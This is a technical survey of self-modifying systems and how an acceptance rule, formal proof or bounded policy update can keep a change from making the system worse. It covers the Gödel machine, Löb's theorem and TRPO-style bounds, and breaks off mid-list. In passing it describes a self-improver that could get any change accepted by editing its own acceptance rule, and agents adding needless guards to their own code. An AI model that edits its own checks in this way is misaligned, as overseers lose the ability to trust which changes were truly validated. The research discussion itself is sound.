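# Guaranteeing that self-modification does not make a system worse

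## What does it mean for a self-modification to make a system worse?

A self-modifying system is a program that can change its own code, settings, memory or method of learning, and then keep running in the changed form. Such changes are attractive because gains can compound. For example, a program that finds a faster way to search can use it to look for its next improvement. A bad change lowers current performance and may also damage the part of the program that makes or checks later changes, so harm can compound as well. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed procedures that let a system keep changing while guaranteeing, in some exact sense, that it does not get worse. But "worse" can mean at least three things, and a procedure that rules out one may still allow the others.

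Only some changes in a running program count as self-modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term self-improvement for durable updates that result from a system's own activity. The text a chatbot can see during one conversation does not count, because it is gone when the conversation ends. In agents that run on a large language model, a durable update can change the model's numerical weights or the scaffold around the model (its prompts, stored memories, tools and control code). The idea is much older than such agents. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, stored its own rules of thumb as code that it could rewrite and test. According to Ren and colleagues, it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and discard unproductive rules. Much of the later work tries to automate this selection.

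### The loop

The *current version* is the system now in use. A *proposer*, often part of the same system, generates a *candidate*, a changed version not yet in use. An *acceptance rule* decides whether the candidate replaces the current version. Papers often call the current version the "incumbent" and the rule the "gate". The next proposal starts from whichever version is kept.

For example, *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a small program that solves a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals, each farther from the start than the one before. The program builds short scripts from a set of nine instructions, such as "go forward until something blocks the way, then turn left", and runs script after script until one reaches the goal. A table of probabilities, in effect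 the program's search settings, determines how likely each instruction is at each place in a script. More likely scripts get running time sooner, so halving a script's probability roughly doubles the time it takes to come up.

Each time a script reaches a goal, the program edits the table. The probability *p* of each instruction the script used rises to *p* + γ(1 − *p*), and the probability *p* of each alternative at that place falls to (1 − γ)*p*, where γ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With nine equally likely instructions and γ = 0.2, one edit raises the successful instruction's probability from 0.11 to 0.29 and lowers each of the other eight to 0.09. The editing routine is the proposer, and the new table is the candidate. In its plain form, the program has no acceptance rule, so every new table takes effect immediately. The simplest rule to add is the *greedy rule*, which tests both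 tables and adopts the new one if its score is higher.

Designers often prevent the system that proposes changes from editing the acceptance rule, since it could otherwise get any change accepted. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), an improver proposes changes to a small model, and a fixed rule determines which are accepted. The model's accuracy on tasks not used in the improvement rose from 20% to 70%. The rule also rejected a change that would have lowered accuracy. A rule that accepts anything that looks better would have accepted that change.

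### Three senses of "worse"

The maze program had difficulty moving from its fifth goal to its sixth. The simplest script for goal 5 has four instructions and ends with "go forward until blocked, turn right". The script for goal 6 is the same except for its last instruction, which jumps back to the third. So the edits that follow a success at goal 5 make the turn more likely and the jump less likely. Schmidhuber and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the table fits goal 5 so closely that it delays the search for goal 6.

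Whether such an edit makes the system worse depends on which of three quantities we use to judge it. The *measured score* is the system's performance on a finite set of tests. The *true score* is its expected performance on the tasks that matter. Somebody has to specify those tasks, and tests can only estimate the true score. The third quantity is the total reward the system will collect over the rest of its life, including gains or losses from this edit's effect on later ones.

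An example with invented numbers shows how much a program's test results can differ from its performance on the tasks that matter. Suppose the only test is to find goal 5 again, but the tasks that matter are goals 5 and 6 in alternation. One edit cuts the search for goal 5 from 100,000 steps to 40,000 but lengthens the search for goal 6 from 200,000 to 500,000. The program has 2.7 million steps left to run.

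| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Measured: steps to find goal 5 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| True: mean steps over goals 5 and 6 | 150,000 | 270,000 |
| Future: goals found in the remaining life, with no further edits | 18 | 10 |

The greedy rule would adopt this edit. The last row understates the harm, because the program edits its table only after a success. It now has ten chances to repair the table instead of eighteen.

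A system's measured score can differ from its true score by chance. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier in rounds. In each round they branched three candidates off the current version and picked the one that scored best on a development set of 13,769 images. The second-round winner beat its parent by 0.428 percentage points on that set, but the difference was −0.016 points on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool and +0.039 on a further 12,804 images. The candidate was most likely about as good as its parent. Picking the highest scorer of several candidates favours whichever one was lucky on the images used to score them.

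Running more tests reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't help when the tests leave out a kind of performance. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that involves no randomness or cheating. A system can solve all ten tasks in a benchmark, but takes longer than the time limit on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first update makes the system fast enough on one task but unable to solve another, which gives a measured score of 1 and a true score of 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. An acceptance rule based on a perfectly accurate reading of the timed benchmark would have adopted all five updates, because the measured score rose each time even though the true score fell. Rerunning the tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

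Measured scores can still be a useful guide. *Lean* is a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) follows agents that rewrite themselves to prove more theorems in it. The agents were selected using a benchmark that grew harder over time. Their solve rate on a fixed set of held-out problems still rose from 12.7% for the first agent to 45.1% at generation 15, though it sometimes fell in between.

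The gap between the true score and future reward is harder to measure. In the maze program, it depends on the learning rate. At γ = 0.95, two consecutive edits leave an unused instruction with 1/400 of its former probability, so scripts that need it take hundreds of times longer to appear. Such edits may suit the present task very well, but when Schmidhuber and colleagues ran the program at high learning rates across changing sets of goals, with no way to undo edits, it failed on many of the goals.

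Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, looked for the same gap in coding agents that rewrite their own code. Two earlier systems had used benchmark scores to choose which agents to develop further. Wang and colleagues compared each agent's score with the best score that any of its descendants later reached, and found correlations between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Noise in the descendants' scores lowers any correlation, but it probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because an estimate that pools the results of an agent's descendants reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.87 in their own system.

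Coding should be the favourable case for self-improvement, because editing one's own code is a coding task. *Hyperagents* (2026) states explicitly that compounding progress in such systems depends on skill at the task and skill at self-modification going together. There is no similar reason to expect an agent that gets better at writing poems to get better at rewriting itself.

### Why a change is hard to judge

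The maze program runs only once, and its clock never resets. Schmidhuber and colleagues designed their method around the consequences. Reward may arrive long after the edit that made it possible, and no one knows in advance how long to wait before judging the edit. Early edits also affect later ones, because the table after goal 5 influences which script comes up next and therefore what the next edit will be. So the program has exactly one observation of a past edit's usefulness, the reward per unit of time since that edit. If that figure has risen, the cause may be the edit, a later edit, or easier tasks. To find out which, the program would have to repeat the same period without the edit, which it cannot do.

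Testing a candidate before adopting it avoids some of this but takes time that the system could have spent collecting reward. Testing can take a lot of time. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, 800 task evaluations on a set of 60 software problems took 517 processor-hours with their own method and 1,231 with an earlier one.

The setting determines how many of these difficulties apply. Coding agents on a benchmark are comparatively easy to judge because the test environment is reset each time and, in the formal setting of Wang and colleagues, only the agent chosen at the end counts. Even there, Wu and colleagues point out that restoring an old version does not recover the resources already used or the opportunities another path would have offered.

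Candidate modifications also tend to combine several changes. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) examines agents that repair their own control code and sometimes add a guard against a failure that never happened. A rule that requires a strictly higher score rejects such a guard on its own, but can accept it alongside two real repairs because the combination scores higher. This happened in only 2 of 60 runs. In both, the useless guard was still in place when the run ended, and such a rule has no step for removing it.

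### Mechanisms and guarantees

Five families of mechanism try to cope with all this.

- Prove first: Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes a system that rewrites itself only after finding a formal proof that the rewrite is useful.
- Bound the size of the change: the system keeps each candidate so close to the current version that any harm has a known ceiling.
- Test first: the system tries the candidate on tasks before deciding, as in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which also keeps an *archive* of earlier versions from which new candidates can branch.
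- Undo afterwards: the system adopts changes freely and later restores an earlier version (a *rollback*) if reward has not picked up, which is how the success-story algorithm of Schmidhuber and colleagues works.
- Divide computing time: versions that perform better get more time to run, and weaker ones fade without anyone deleting them.

These mechanisms offer guarantees of different strengths. Most concern *false acceptances*, where the system adopts a candidate whose true score is no higher than the current version's. Adopting a useless change therefore counts as a false acceptance, as does adopting a harmful one.

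- Every adopted change is better. Moser and colleagues use the logicians' word "sound" for an acceptance rule with this property.
- The chance of any false acceptance, over the whole series of changes, stays below a limit such as 5%. This is the form that Wu and colleagues use.
- The share of false acceptances among all adopted changes stays below a limit. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied limits on both the number and the ratio of bad approvals in 2021, for updates to medical prediction software.
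- The surviving history shows rising reward. Under the *success-story criterion*, reward per unit of time, measured up to now, must be higher since each surviving change than since the one before it.

The third promise is stricter than the second. If a system adopts 100 changes, a 5% limit on the share of false ones allows five, while a 5% limit on the chance of adopting any means that at least 95 in 100 such systems never adopt one. The fourth promise covers only the record so far. A maze program that has found 2 goals per million steps over its whole life, 3 since its first surviving edit and 5 since its second meets the criterion, even if it does worse over the next million steps. The first three promises are usually about the true score on stated tasks, so they do not guarantee future reward either. Wu and colleagues say that their method's certificates do not cover the comparison of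 entire futures that the Gödel machine's proofs are meant to cover.

A program that refuses every candidate satisfies all four guarantees. Because it adopts nothing, it never adopts a bad change, its share of false acceptances is zero by the usual convention, and its history contains no change that failed to help. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge this about their own criterion, and Moser and colleagues add that a rule that accepts everything never misses an improvement. A guarantee therefore means little unless we also know the rule's *power*, the probability that it adopts a candidate that is truly better.

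Wu and colleagues measured this with a program that tunes one setting of a numerical integration routine, scored by how many of 36 problems it solves accurately enough. They ran each rule for accepting changes 2,000 times, with 40 rounds per run. Refusing every change produced no false acceptances and left the program solving 47.22% of the problems. Their statistical rule also produced no false acceptances and reached 77.66%. A rule that adopted whatever looked better on eight sampled problems made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of the runs but still reached 75.82%. Mistakes did little harm there because a later round could move the setting back. The same rule might do much worse where a bad change is permanent.

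*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) states the same point as two formal conditions. Let δₙ be the probability that the rule accepts an unsafe change at step *n*, and let TPRₙ be its power at that step. False acceptance here means adopting an unsafe change, which is narrower than adopting a useless one. Over an endless series of proposals, the sum of the δₙ must stay finite and the sum of the TPRₙ must grow without limit. A rule that refuses every change meets the first condition, because every δₙ is zero, but fails the second, because its power is also zero at every step.

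## Can a system prove that a change is an improvement before making it?

The most demanding guarantee proposed for self-modification is that every change a system adopts will be an improvement. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, described a program that would meet this standard by changing itself only after proving that the change was useful. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal statement can refer to itself. Nobody has built a complete one, but in theory its guarantee covers the total reward the system will collect over the rest of its life, which few later methods attempt. To work, the machine needs a correct formal description of itself and its surroundings, and it has to find its proofs in time.

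### The parts of the machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) starts from an ordinary computer that runs for *T* steps. Its program, *p*, has two parts that share the running time. A solver interacts with the environment to collect reward, and it can use any existing learning method, including the maze program described earlier. A proof searcher looks for rewrites of *p* and proofs that they are useful. A rewrite may change anything in *p*, including the proof searcher and the test that rewrites must pass, which many other designs protect from editing. A rewrite of the test only has to pass the current version of the test.

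The proofs start from axioms stored in *p*, which cover six subjects:

- the hardware, for example that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless a jump is due
- rewards and costs, for example that total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits both read 1
- the environment, where the axioms can be anything from a complete description to the bare assumption that its responses follow some computable probability distribution
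- ordinary mathematics, including probability theory
- the initial contents of memory, including *p* itself
- the utility function, which defines what the machine should maximise

It may seem circular for *p* to contain a full description of *p*, but a program can include a routine that prints the whole program. The usual utility function is the expected sum of rewards *r* from the present step to the end of life:

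*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*]

Here *s* is the state of the machine's memory and *Env* is the state of the environment. The machine could otherwise earn reward during the time it spends searching for proofs, so *u* already accounts for the reward lost to the search.

The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write the proofs. A technique can add an axiom to the proof, apply a rule of inference to two earlier lines, delete a line, or propose a piece of code, which Schmidhuber calls the *switchprog*, as the rewrite. It can also read part of the machine's memory and enter the contents as a theorem with a time label, since running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its result. No other instruction can alter the proof, so it never contains an invalid line.

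Each technique *w* has a starting probability *P*(*w*), which is lower for longer techniques. In phase *i* the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 1/2ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ*P*(*w*) steps. A technique with probability 1/1,024 therefore first runs in phase 10, for a single step, and gets 1,024 steps in phase 20. Schmidhuber shows that this order of search is as good as any other up to a constant factor, but that constant is 1/*P*(*w*), which can be enormous. With ten instructions to choose from, a particular technique of 30 instructions has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search takes about 10³³ steps, or 30 million billion years at a billion steps per second.

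Schmidhuber responds that the initial searcher is only a starting point. Designers can supply useful theorems as extra axioms, the searcher can reuse techniques that worked before, and the machine can rewrite the searcher once it proves that the rewrite would be beneficial. The slow initial search must still find the first such rewrite.

### The target theorem

The machine rewrites itself only after it has proved a statement of one particular form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

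*u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (switchbit(*t*₁) = 1), *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (switchbit(*t*₁) = 0), *Env*(*t*₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit in memory that starts at 0. The symbol ⊕ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". The formula means that the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life is higher if it runs the switchprog at time *t*₁ than if it keeps running *p* unchanged. The time *t*₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. When the proof is complete, a routine confirms that *t*₁ has not passed, sets the bit to 1, waits until *t*₁ is over and hands control to the switchprog.

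The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected reward of carrying on with *p* unchanged for now, and it includes the expected reward from any later switches. This is because *p* contains the proof searcher, which would keep running and might find a better switchprog.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 units of reward per hour. Its proof searcher finds change A, which raises the rate to 12 but deletes the searcher to free memory. If the machine keeps searching, it will find change B after 100 more hours, and B raises the rate to 15.

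| Choice | Reward over the remaining 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Never change | 10,000 |
| Adopt A now | 12,000 |
| Keep searching, adopt B after 100 hours | 14,500 |
| Adopt a version of A that keeps the searcher, then B after 100 hours | 14,700 |

A greedy rule adopts A because A's rate is higher than the present one. The Gödel machine instead compares the total it would earn by adopting A, 12,000, with the total it would earn otherwise, 14,500. The target theorem for A is therefore false, and a machine with true axioms won't prove it. The version of A that keeps the searcher passes this comparison, because it earns more in the meantime and doesn't reduce later earnings.

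Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* generalises this. It assumes that designers can express the utility function formally and that the proof system is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine executes a switchprog because it has proved a target theorem, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem already includes the comparison with all later alternatives. The machine only needs to show which option has higher utility, without calculating either value.

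"Globally optimal" is a strong phrase for this result, because the theorem compares a change only with what this particular searcher would go on to find. The worse the searcher, the easier it is for a change to pass. Suppose the searcher in the example needed 700 hours to find B and would find nothing else before then. Waiting would be worth 11,500, less than the 12,000 from A. The theorem would still hold, even though the machine would adopt A, delete its searcher and never reach B.

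The same comparison protects later changes. A rewrite that damaged the proof searcher would lower the reward from every improvement the searcher might have found, so this loss counts against the rewrite. A rewrite may replace the utility function, but only if the machine proves that the replacement is better according to the old one. The machine can't switch to a function that assigns huge rewards for nothing, because those rewards have no value under the old function.

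Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that replaces > with ≥, so the machine changes itself as soon as it has proved that the change won't make things worse. This version rules out harmful changes but can adopt useless ones, which count here as false acceptances. He gives the example of a household robot with an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. The robot has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that setting off now is better than staying at home, and leave the details for later.

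### What the guarantee rests on

A consistent set of axioms can still be false. For example, the axioms might describe a lever that gives a reward at every press, forever, when the real lever will break after a day. The machine may correctly deduce from these axioms that it should delete everything except the code for pressing the lever. Schmidhuber notes that in some dull environments the best rewrite does make the machine stupid, deleting even its proof searcher. But here, when the lever breaks, the machine will have no program left that could detect the problem.

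Bas Steunebrink, who worked on an implementation in Schmidhuber's group, came to see this dependence as the main weakness of relying on proof. He told the Future of Life Institute, which funds AI safety research, that designers cannot fully describe an environment or foresee which environments a system will end up in. A proof made for one setting may not carry over to another. Schmidhuber's design does allow for ignorance, since the axioms can state that the environment is one of a large set of possibilities. But weaker assumptions let the machine prove fewer changes useful, and more detailed ones are more likely to be wrong.

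The maze program shows which improvements are easier to prove. The machine would need axioms describing the maze to prove that a new table of probabilities will find goal 6 sooner, and with those axioms it could work out the path directly. It needs only the axioms about its own hardware and code to prove that a faster routine produces the same scripts in half the time. Proof is therefore better suited to speeding up known computations than to changing what a system has learned about the world. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that formal reasoning about learning systems can handle chance, but someone has to obtain the model and the proof. Their method replaces the proof with a statistical test.

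Even the hardware axioms are idealised. Physical computers make errors, and Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine would have to work with statements that hold only with some probability. A proof would then no longer completely rule out a harmful change.

Even with true axioms, the machine misses useful changes that it can't prove are useful. Gödel showed that if a computer can list a consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. The statement that a change is useful can be one of them, and then even a machine with unlimited time would have to ignore the change. Schmidhuber concedes that one can construct environments in which no target theorem is provable, though he thinks general results about undecidability matter less for a machine with a finite life and a finite number of events to reason about. Other changes have proofs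 that the machine won't find before its life ends, or that would take more resources to find than the change would justify.

Schmidhuber seems too quick to dismiss these limits on the grounds that humans can't do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. People often adopt useful changes without proof, and so do programs that rely on tests. In the integration experiment by Wu and colleagues, the program improved a great deal on statistical evidence alone. A Gödel machine that finds no proof performs like a program that rejects every proposed change, except that it also spends part of its time searching for proofs.

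### Trusting a successor

Another difficulty arises when the rewritten program will itself act on proofs. The old program can't check everything its successor will ever do, so it needs a more general argument. The natural one is that the successor acts only when it has proved that the action serves the goal, and that whatever it proves is true, so its actions will serve the goal. The old program can establish the first premise by reading the successor's code, but the second premise is a problem if both programs use the same proof system.

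The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Call the proof system *T*, and write □φ for "*T* proves φ". Löb's theorem is that if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ. In other words, *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway.

The proof uses a sentence ψ constructed so that *T* proves ψ to be equivalent to □ψ → φ.

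1. Suppose *T* proves ψ. Then *T* also proves □ψ, because it can verify its own proofs. Combining the two, it proves φ.
2. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. If *T* also proves □φ → φ, it follows that *T* proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ. So *T* proves ψ, and by step 1 it proves φ.

If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

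*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to programs that build their own successors. Suppose a program takes an action only after proving, in a formal system *T*, that the action leads to its goal. It must decide whether to hand over to a faster copy, which will have to cross a maze nobody has drawn yet. The copy will take a path only after proving in *T* that the path leads to the exit. To approve the copy by a general argument, the old program must prove in *T* that, for any path, if *T* proves the path leads to the exit, then it does. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for paths it can already prove lead to the exit. The program therefore can't use this argument to approve even a copy that differs from it only in speed.

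Every proof-based method rejects some safe changes, but the loss here is harder to accept because it includes the basic step of self-improvement, replacing oneself with a better version of the same thing. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call agents "tiling" if they can take this step repeatedly, each approving a successor of very similar design with the same goals, like identical tiles in a row.

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom that everything *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. A program that uses *T*₅ can approve a successor that uses *T*₄. After five rewrites the program is down to *T*₀ and can't approve another. Starting at *T*₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ allows a million rewrites, which might be enough in practice. But the system can prove less after each rewrite, and its successors aren't copies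 of it in the sense that tiling requires.

An endless chain of systems would never run out, but it can permit faulty reasoning. Suppose a program's goal is that someone press a button at some time. The program reasons that its successor will act only with a proof that the button gets pressed, so it trusts that proof and leaves the pressing to the successor. The successor reasons the same way about the next program, and the button is never pressed. Logicians at MIRI called this the procrastination paradox.

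Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also covers parametric polymorphism, a method that adds an unspecified whole number κ to the proof system and lowers it by one with each act of trust. Because no axiom fixes the value of κ, the old program and the new one can use the same axioms. But the programs get only a limited form of trust, which suits goals such as "no disaster in the next κ steps" better than goals about the whole future. Technical methods like this avoid the obstacle in simple settings, but the paper leaves open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

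This question has been hard to answer. The *Tiling Agents* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, lists two attempts from 2018 to use probabilistic reasoning instead of strict proof. Both are by a user called Diffractor, who titled one "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard" and described the other as preliminary. The researcher Abram Demski was still looking for people to work on the problem with him in *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024), which broadened it to the question of when one intelligence can trust another.

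The obstacle affects some of a Gödel machine's rewrites more than others. If a new solver gives the same outputs sooner, the machine may be able to compare the two programs directly, without assuming that everything *T* proves is true. A rewrite of the searcher looks harder to justify. A faster searcher mainly makes later rewrites happen sooner, so to show that it raises reward, the machine seems to need the general claim that the rewrites it proves useful really are useful. Löb's theorem makes that claim hard to prove, although Schmidhuber suggests that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines may be easy to prove worthwhile. He is right that a proof of a target theorem covers all the later changes that the rewrite affects, but it is an open question how many interesting rewrites have such a proof.

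### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink made the most concrete attempt, which he described in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He split the machine into a solver, a searcher and a scheduler that divides time between the two, and the searcher can rewrite all three. To run it, he wrote Sleight, a programming system in which running code can read and change its own source code, variables and call stack (the record of which routines are waiting for others to finish). A process in Sleight can break itself, but it can't crash the underlying system.

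Two technical problems had to be solved first. A self-modifying program needs to choose when to inspect itself, so Sleight splits its work into tiny blocks and permits an interruption between any two of them. This gave about 50 million opportunities per second on an ordinary desktop computer. The program also needs a finite description of itself. Some earlier systems let code inspect the interpreter that ran it, then the interpreter that ran that interpreter, and in theory so on forever. Steunebrink objected that the rules governing such a machine's behaviour would have no foundation. Sleight imitates this chain of interpreters with a single interpreter and a stack of its saved states, so no interpreter runs inside another.

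With this in place, Steunebrink thought the problem of letting a machine inspect and change itself at any moment was solved, but he had not solved the problem of proving that a change is an improvement. He was still trying to encode the rules of the system's behaviour inside a program running on that system, which is roughly the job of the hardware axioms. He named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. Theorem provers are usually designed to reason about things that don't change, and he didn't know how well existing ones would work on code that is running during the proof, contains the prover itself and has limited resources.

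Steunebrink also doubted that anyone could start such a machine and simply wait. In the interview he compared raising an AI system to raising a child, with long interaction, occasional tests and corrections. He was working on both approaches at the time. His next project, experience-based AI, took the second, and Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, lists a recommended grant of $196,650 for it. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016) explained the change of direction. It argued that research on self-improvement usually starts with an agent and a candidate, and considers whether the agent can prove that the candidate is beneficial and safe. This skips where good candidates come from and how to build a system that can judge them. The Gödel machine does generate its own candidates, since its proof techniques write the switchprogs as well as the proofs. But it finds them by working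 through possible programs in order of probability, which takes the enormous amount of computation described above.

No full Gödel machine exists. Several recent systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, use the name but replace proof with testing. The self-modifying Lean agents mentioned earlier are closer to the original in one respect, because they write formal proofs that a computer checks. But those proofs are about mathematical problems, and a benchmark score determines which rewritten agents are kept. To prove that their own rewrites are improvements, the agents would need axioms from which a large language model's future performance follows, and nobody has written those.

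## Can a change be kept small enough that it cannot do harm?

The Gödel machine needs a correct description of its environment before it can prove anything about a change. Theorems in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward, require much less. They give an upper limit on the harm a change can do, using only a few numbers and a measure of how far the new behaviour departs from the old. If the estimated gain exceeds this limit, the change is an improvement. But the limits are so high that they permit only tiny changes, so practical algorithms make larger ones and give up the guarantee.

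### Why data from the old policy can mislead

These theorems concern changes to a system's policy, the rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation, or state. A system considering a new policy has data only from the old one, and the new policy may lead it into different states.

Suppose a controller runs a pump with two valves and decides on valve A first, then on valve B. Opening one valve raises output by 1, but opening both bursts a pipe and lowers it by 10. The current policy keeps both shut. Compared with that policy, opening A alone gains 1 and so does opening B alone, so a policy that opens both seems to gain 2, but it actually loses 10. The current policy has never decided on B with A already open, so its data contain nothing about that state.

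Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact identity for the difference between two policies. Let η(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, where a reward *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size and the discount factor γ is just below 1. The *advantage* *A*(*s*, *a*) is the extra reward from taking action *a* once in state *s* and then following π, compared with following π throughout. For a new policy π′:

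η(π′) = η(π) + Σₛ ρ′(*s*) Σₐ π′(*a*|*s*) *A*(*s*, *a*)

Here ρ′(*s*) is how often the new policy visits state *s*, with later visits discounted in the same way. In the pump example (ignoring discounting), opening A has an advantage of 1. Once A is open, opening B turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 10, so its advantage is −11 and the total is −10.

The system can't observe the new policy's visits, ρ′, without running that policy, so it usually estimates the return from the old policy's visits, ρ. This estimate is wrong only when the new policy departs from the old one at least twice, since the first departure leads to an unfamiliar state and the next happens there. If the probability of a departure is a small number α, the gain is roughly proportional to α and the error to α². So if the estimated return improves in some direction, a small enough step in that direction also improves the true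 return.

### Mixing in a little of the new policy

Kakade and Langford's algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*, follows the old policy most of the time and lets the new one choose each action with probability α:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′

A pump controller that opens each valve with probability α has an expected gain of 2α − 12α². The expected gain is 0.07 at α = 0.05, but α = 0.5 gives an expected loss of 2.

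To find a safe α without knowing the environment, let 𝔸 be the average advantage of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits. Let ε be the largest size, positive or negative, of the new policy's expected advantage in any one state. Kakade and Langford scale total reward to lie between 0 and *R*, the largest reward for a single step, and prove that

η(π_new) − η(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [𝔸 − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))]

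The subtracted term accounts for unfamiliar states. Choosing α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4*R*) guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8*R*). With γ = 0.99, *R* = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the new policy chooses one action in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

The full algorithm estimates 𝔸 from samples and stops when the estimate is too small to rely on. The designers set in advance the probability that every update is an improvement. But the score that improves is measured from starting states drawn from a distribution the designers choose. This distribution is usually more even than the real one, so that the system also learns about rarely visited states. Kakade and Langford say that an update can't in general improve both this score and the score measured from the real starting states.

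The algorithm also needs many samples. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) found that on a grid of 16 squares it needed more than the roughly 1,400 episodes their plots covered to make a single change.

### The trust-region bound

Mixtures are awkward when the policy is a neural network, because each update adds another network to the mixture. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any new policy. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In each state this is the average, over the old policy's actions, of the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, and it is 0 when the policies agree. They prove that

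η(π′) ≥ *L*(π′) − *C* × *D*, where *C* = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

*L* is the estimated return, *D* is the divergence in the state where the two policies differ most, and ε is now the largest size of any action's advantage in any state.

The procedure picks the policy with the highest right-hand side. The current policy is one of the options, and its right-hand side equals its true return because its divergence from itself is 0. The chosen policy's right-hand side is therefore at least as high as the current policy's true return, and the chosen policy's true return is at least as high as its right-hand side. So the return never falls from one update to the next.

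With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, *C* is 3,960. If a policy that used to go left or right with equal probability now goes left 57% of the time, the divergence is about 0.01 and the penalty is about 39.6. The estimated gain can't exceed ε/(1 − γ) = 10, its value if every action had the largest possible advantage, so the bound can't guarantee that this change is an improvement. It doesn't usefully limit the harm either, because the identity already shows that no policy in this example can lose more than 10.

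The penalty is so large because the bound covers the worst case. With γ = 0.99, there are effectively 100 steps at which the new policy can depart from the old, and each departure can spoil about 100 later steps. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the largest permitted change as (1 − γ)/(8γ), measured as the share of probability that moves from some actions to others. Here that is 0.0013, so the left-right policy could move from 50% to at most 50.13%.

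The practical algorithm, TRPO, departs from the theory in three ways:

- It drops the penalty and sets a fixed limit on the divergence, which was 0.01 in the experiments.
- It applies the limit to the average over visited states instead of the worst state.
- It treats its estimates of the advantages as if they were exact.

The theory still assures us that some sufficiently small step in an improving direction helps, but not that 0.01 is small enough. Schulman and colleagues' evidence for 0.01 is experimental. TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty never produced a hop or a walk that moved forward. They report that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement", which fairly describes a method that works well without a guarantee.

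Later work has refined the bound but has not closed this gap. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a sharper inequality between two measures of divergence. This would halve the penalty in the example to 19.8, which is still nearly twice the largest possible gain. *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse* (2022) uses a version of the bound that penalises the average divergence, which a system can estimate from its own data. This matters because estimating the worst-case terms of such bounds can take exponentially many samples in large state spaces, according to *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

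*Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) derives a similar bound for GRPO, a method for training language models that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The constants in that bound depend on the policy and the data, so designers can't calculate them just once. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why its method isn't guaranteed to improve steadily. A proof would need a small limit on the error in estimated returns for every state and action, but the method has only a rough indicator of where its model is unreliable.

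### Testing a candidate on old records

Thomas and colleagues took a different approach, which doesn't require the new policy to be close to the old one. The user sets a baseline, normally the performance of the initial policy, and a permitted error probability δ, such as 5%. The algorithm then goes through four steps:

1. Use a fifth of the recorded episodes to find one candidate.
2. Multiply the return of each remaining episode by the probability of its actions under the candidate, divided by their probability under the policy that produced them.
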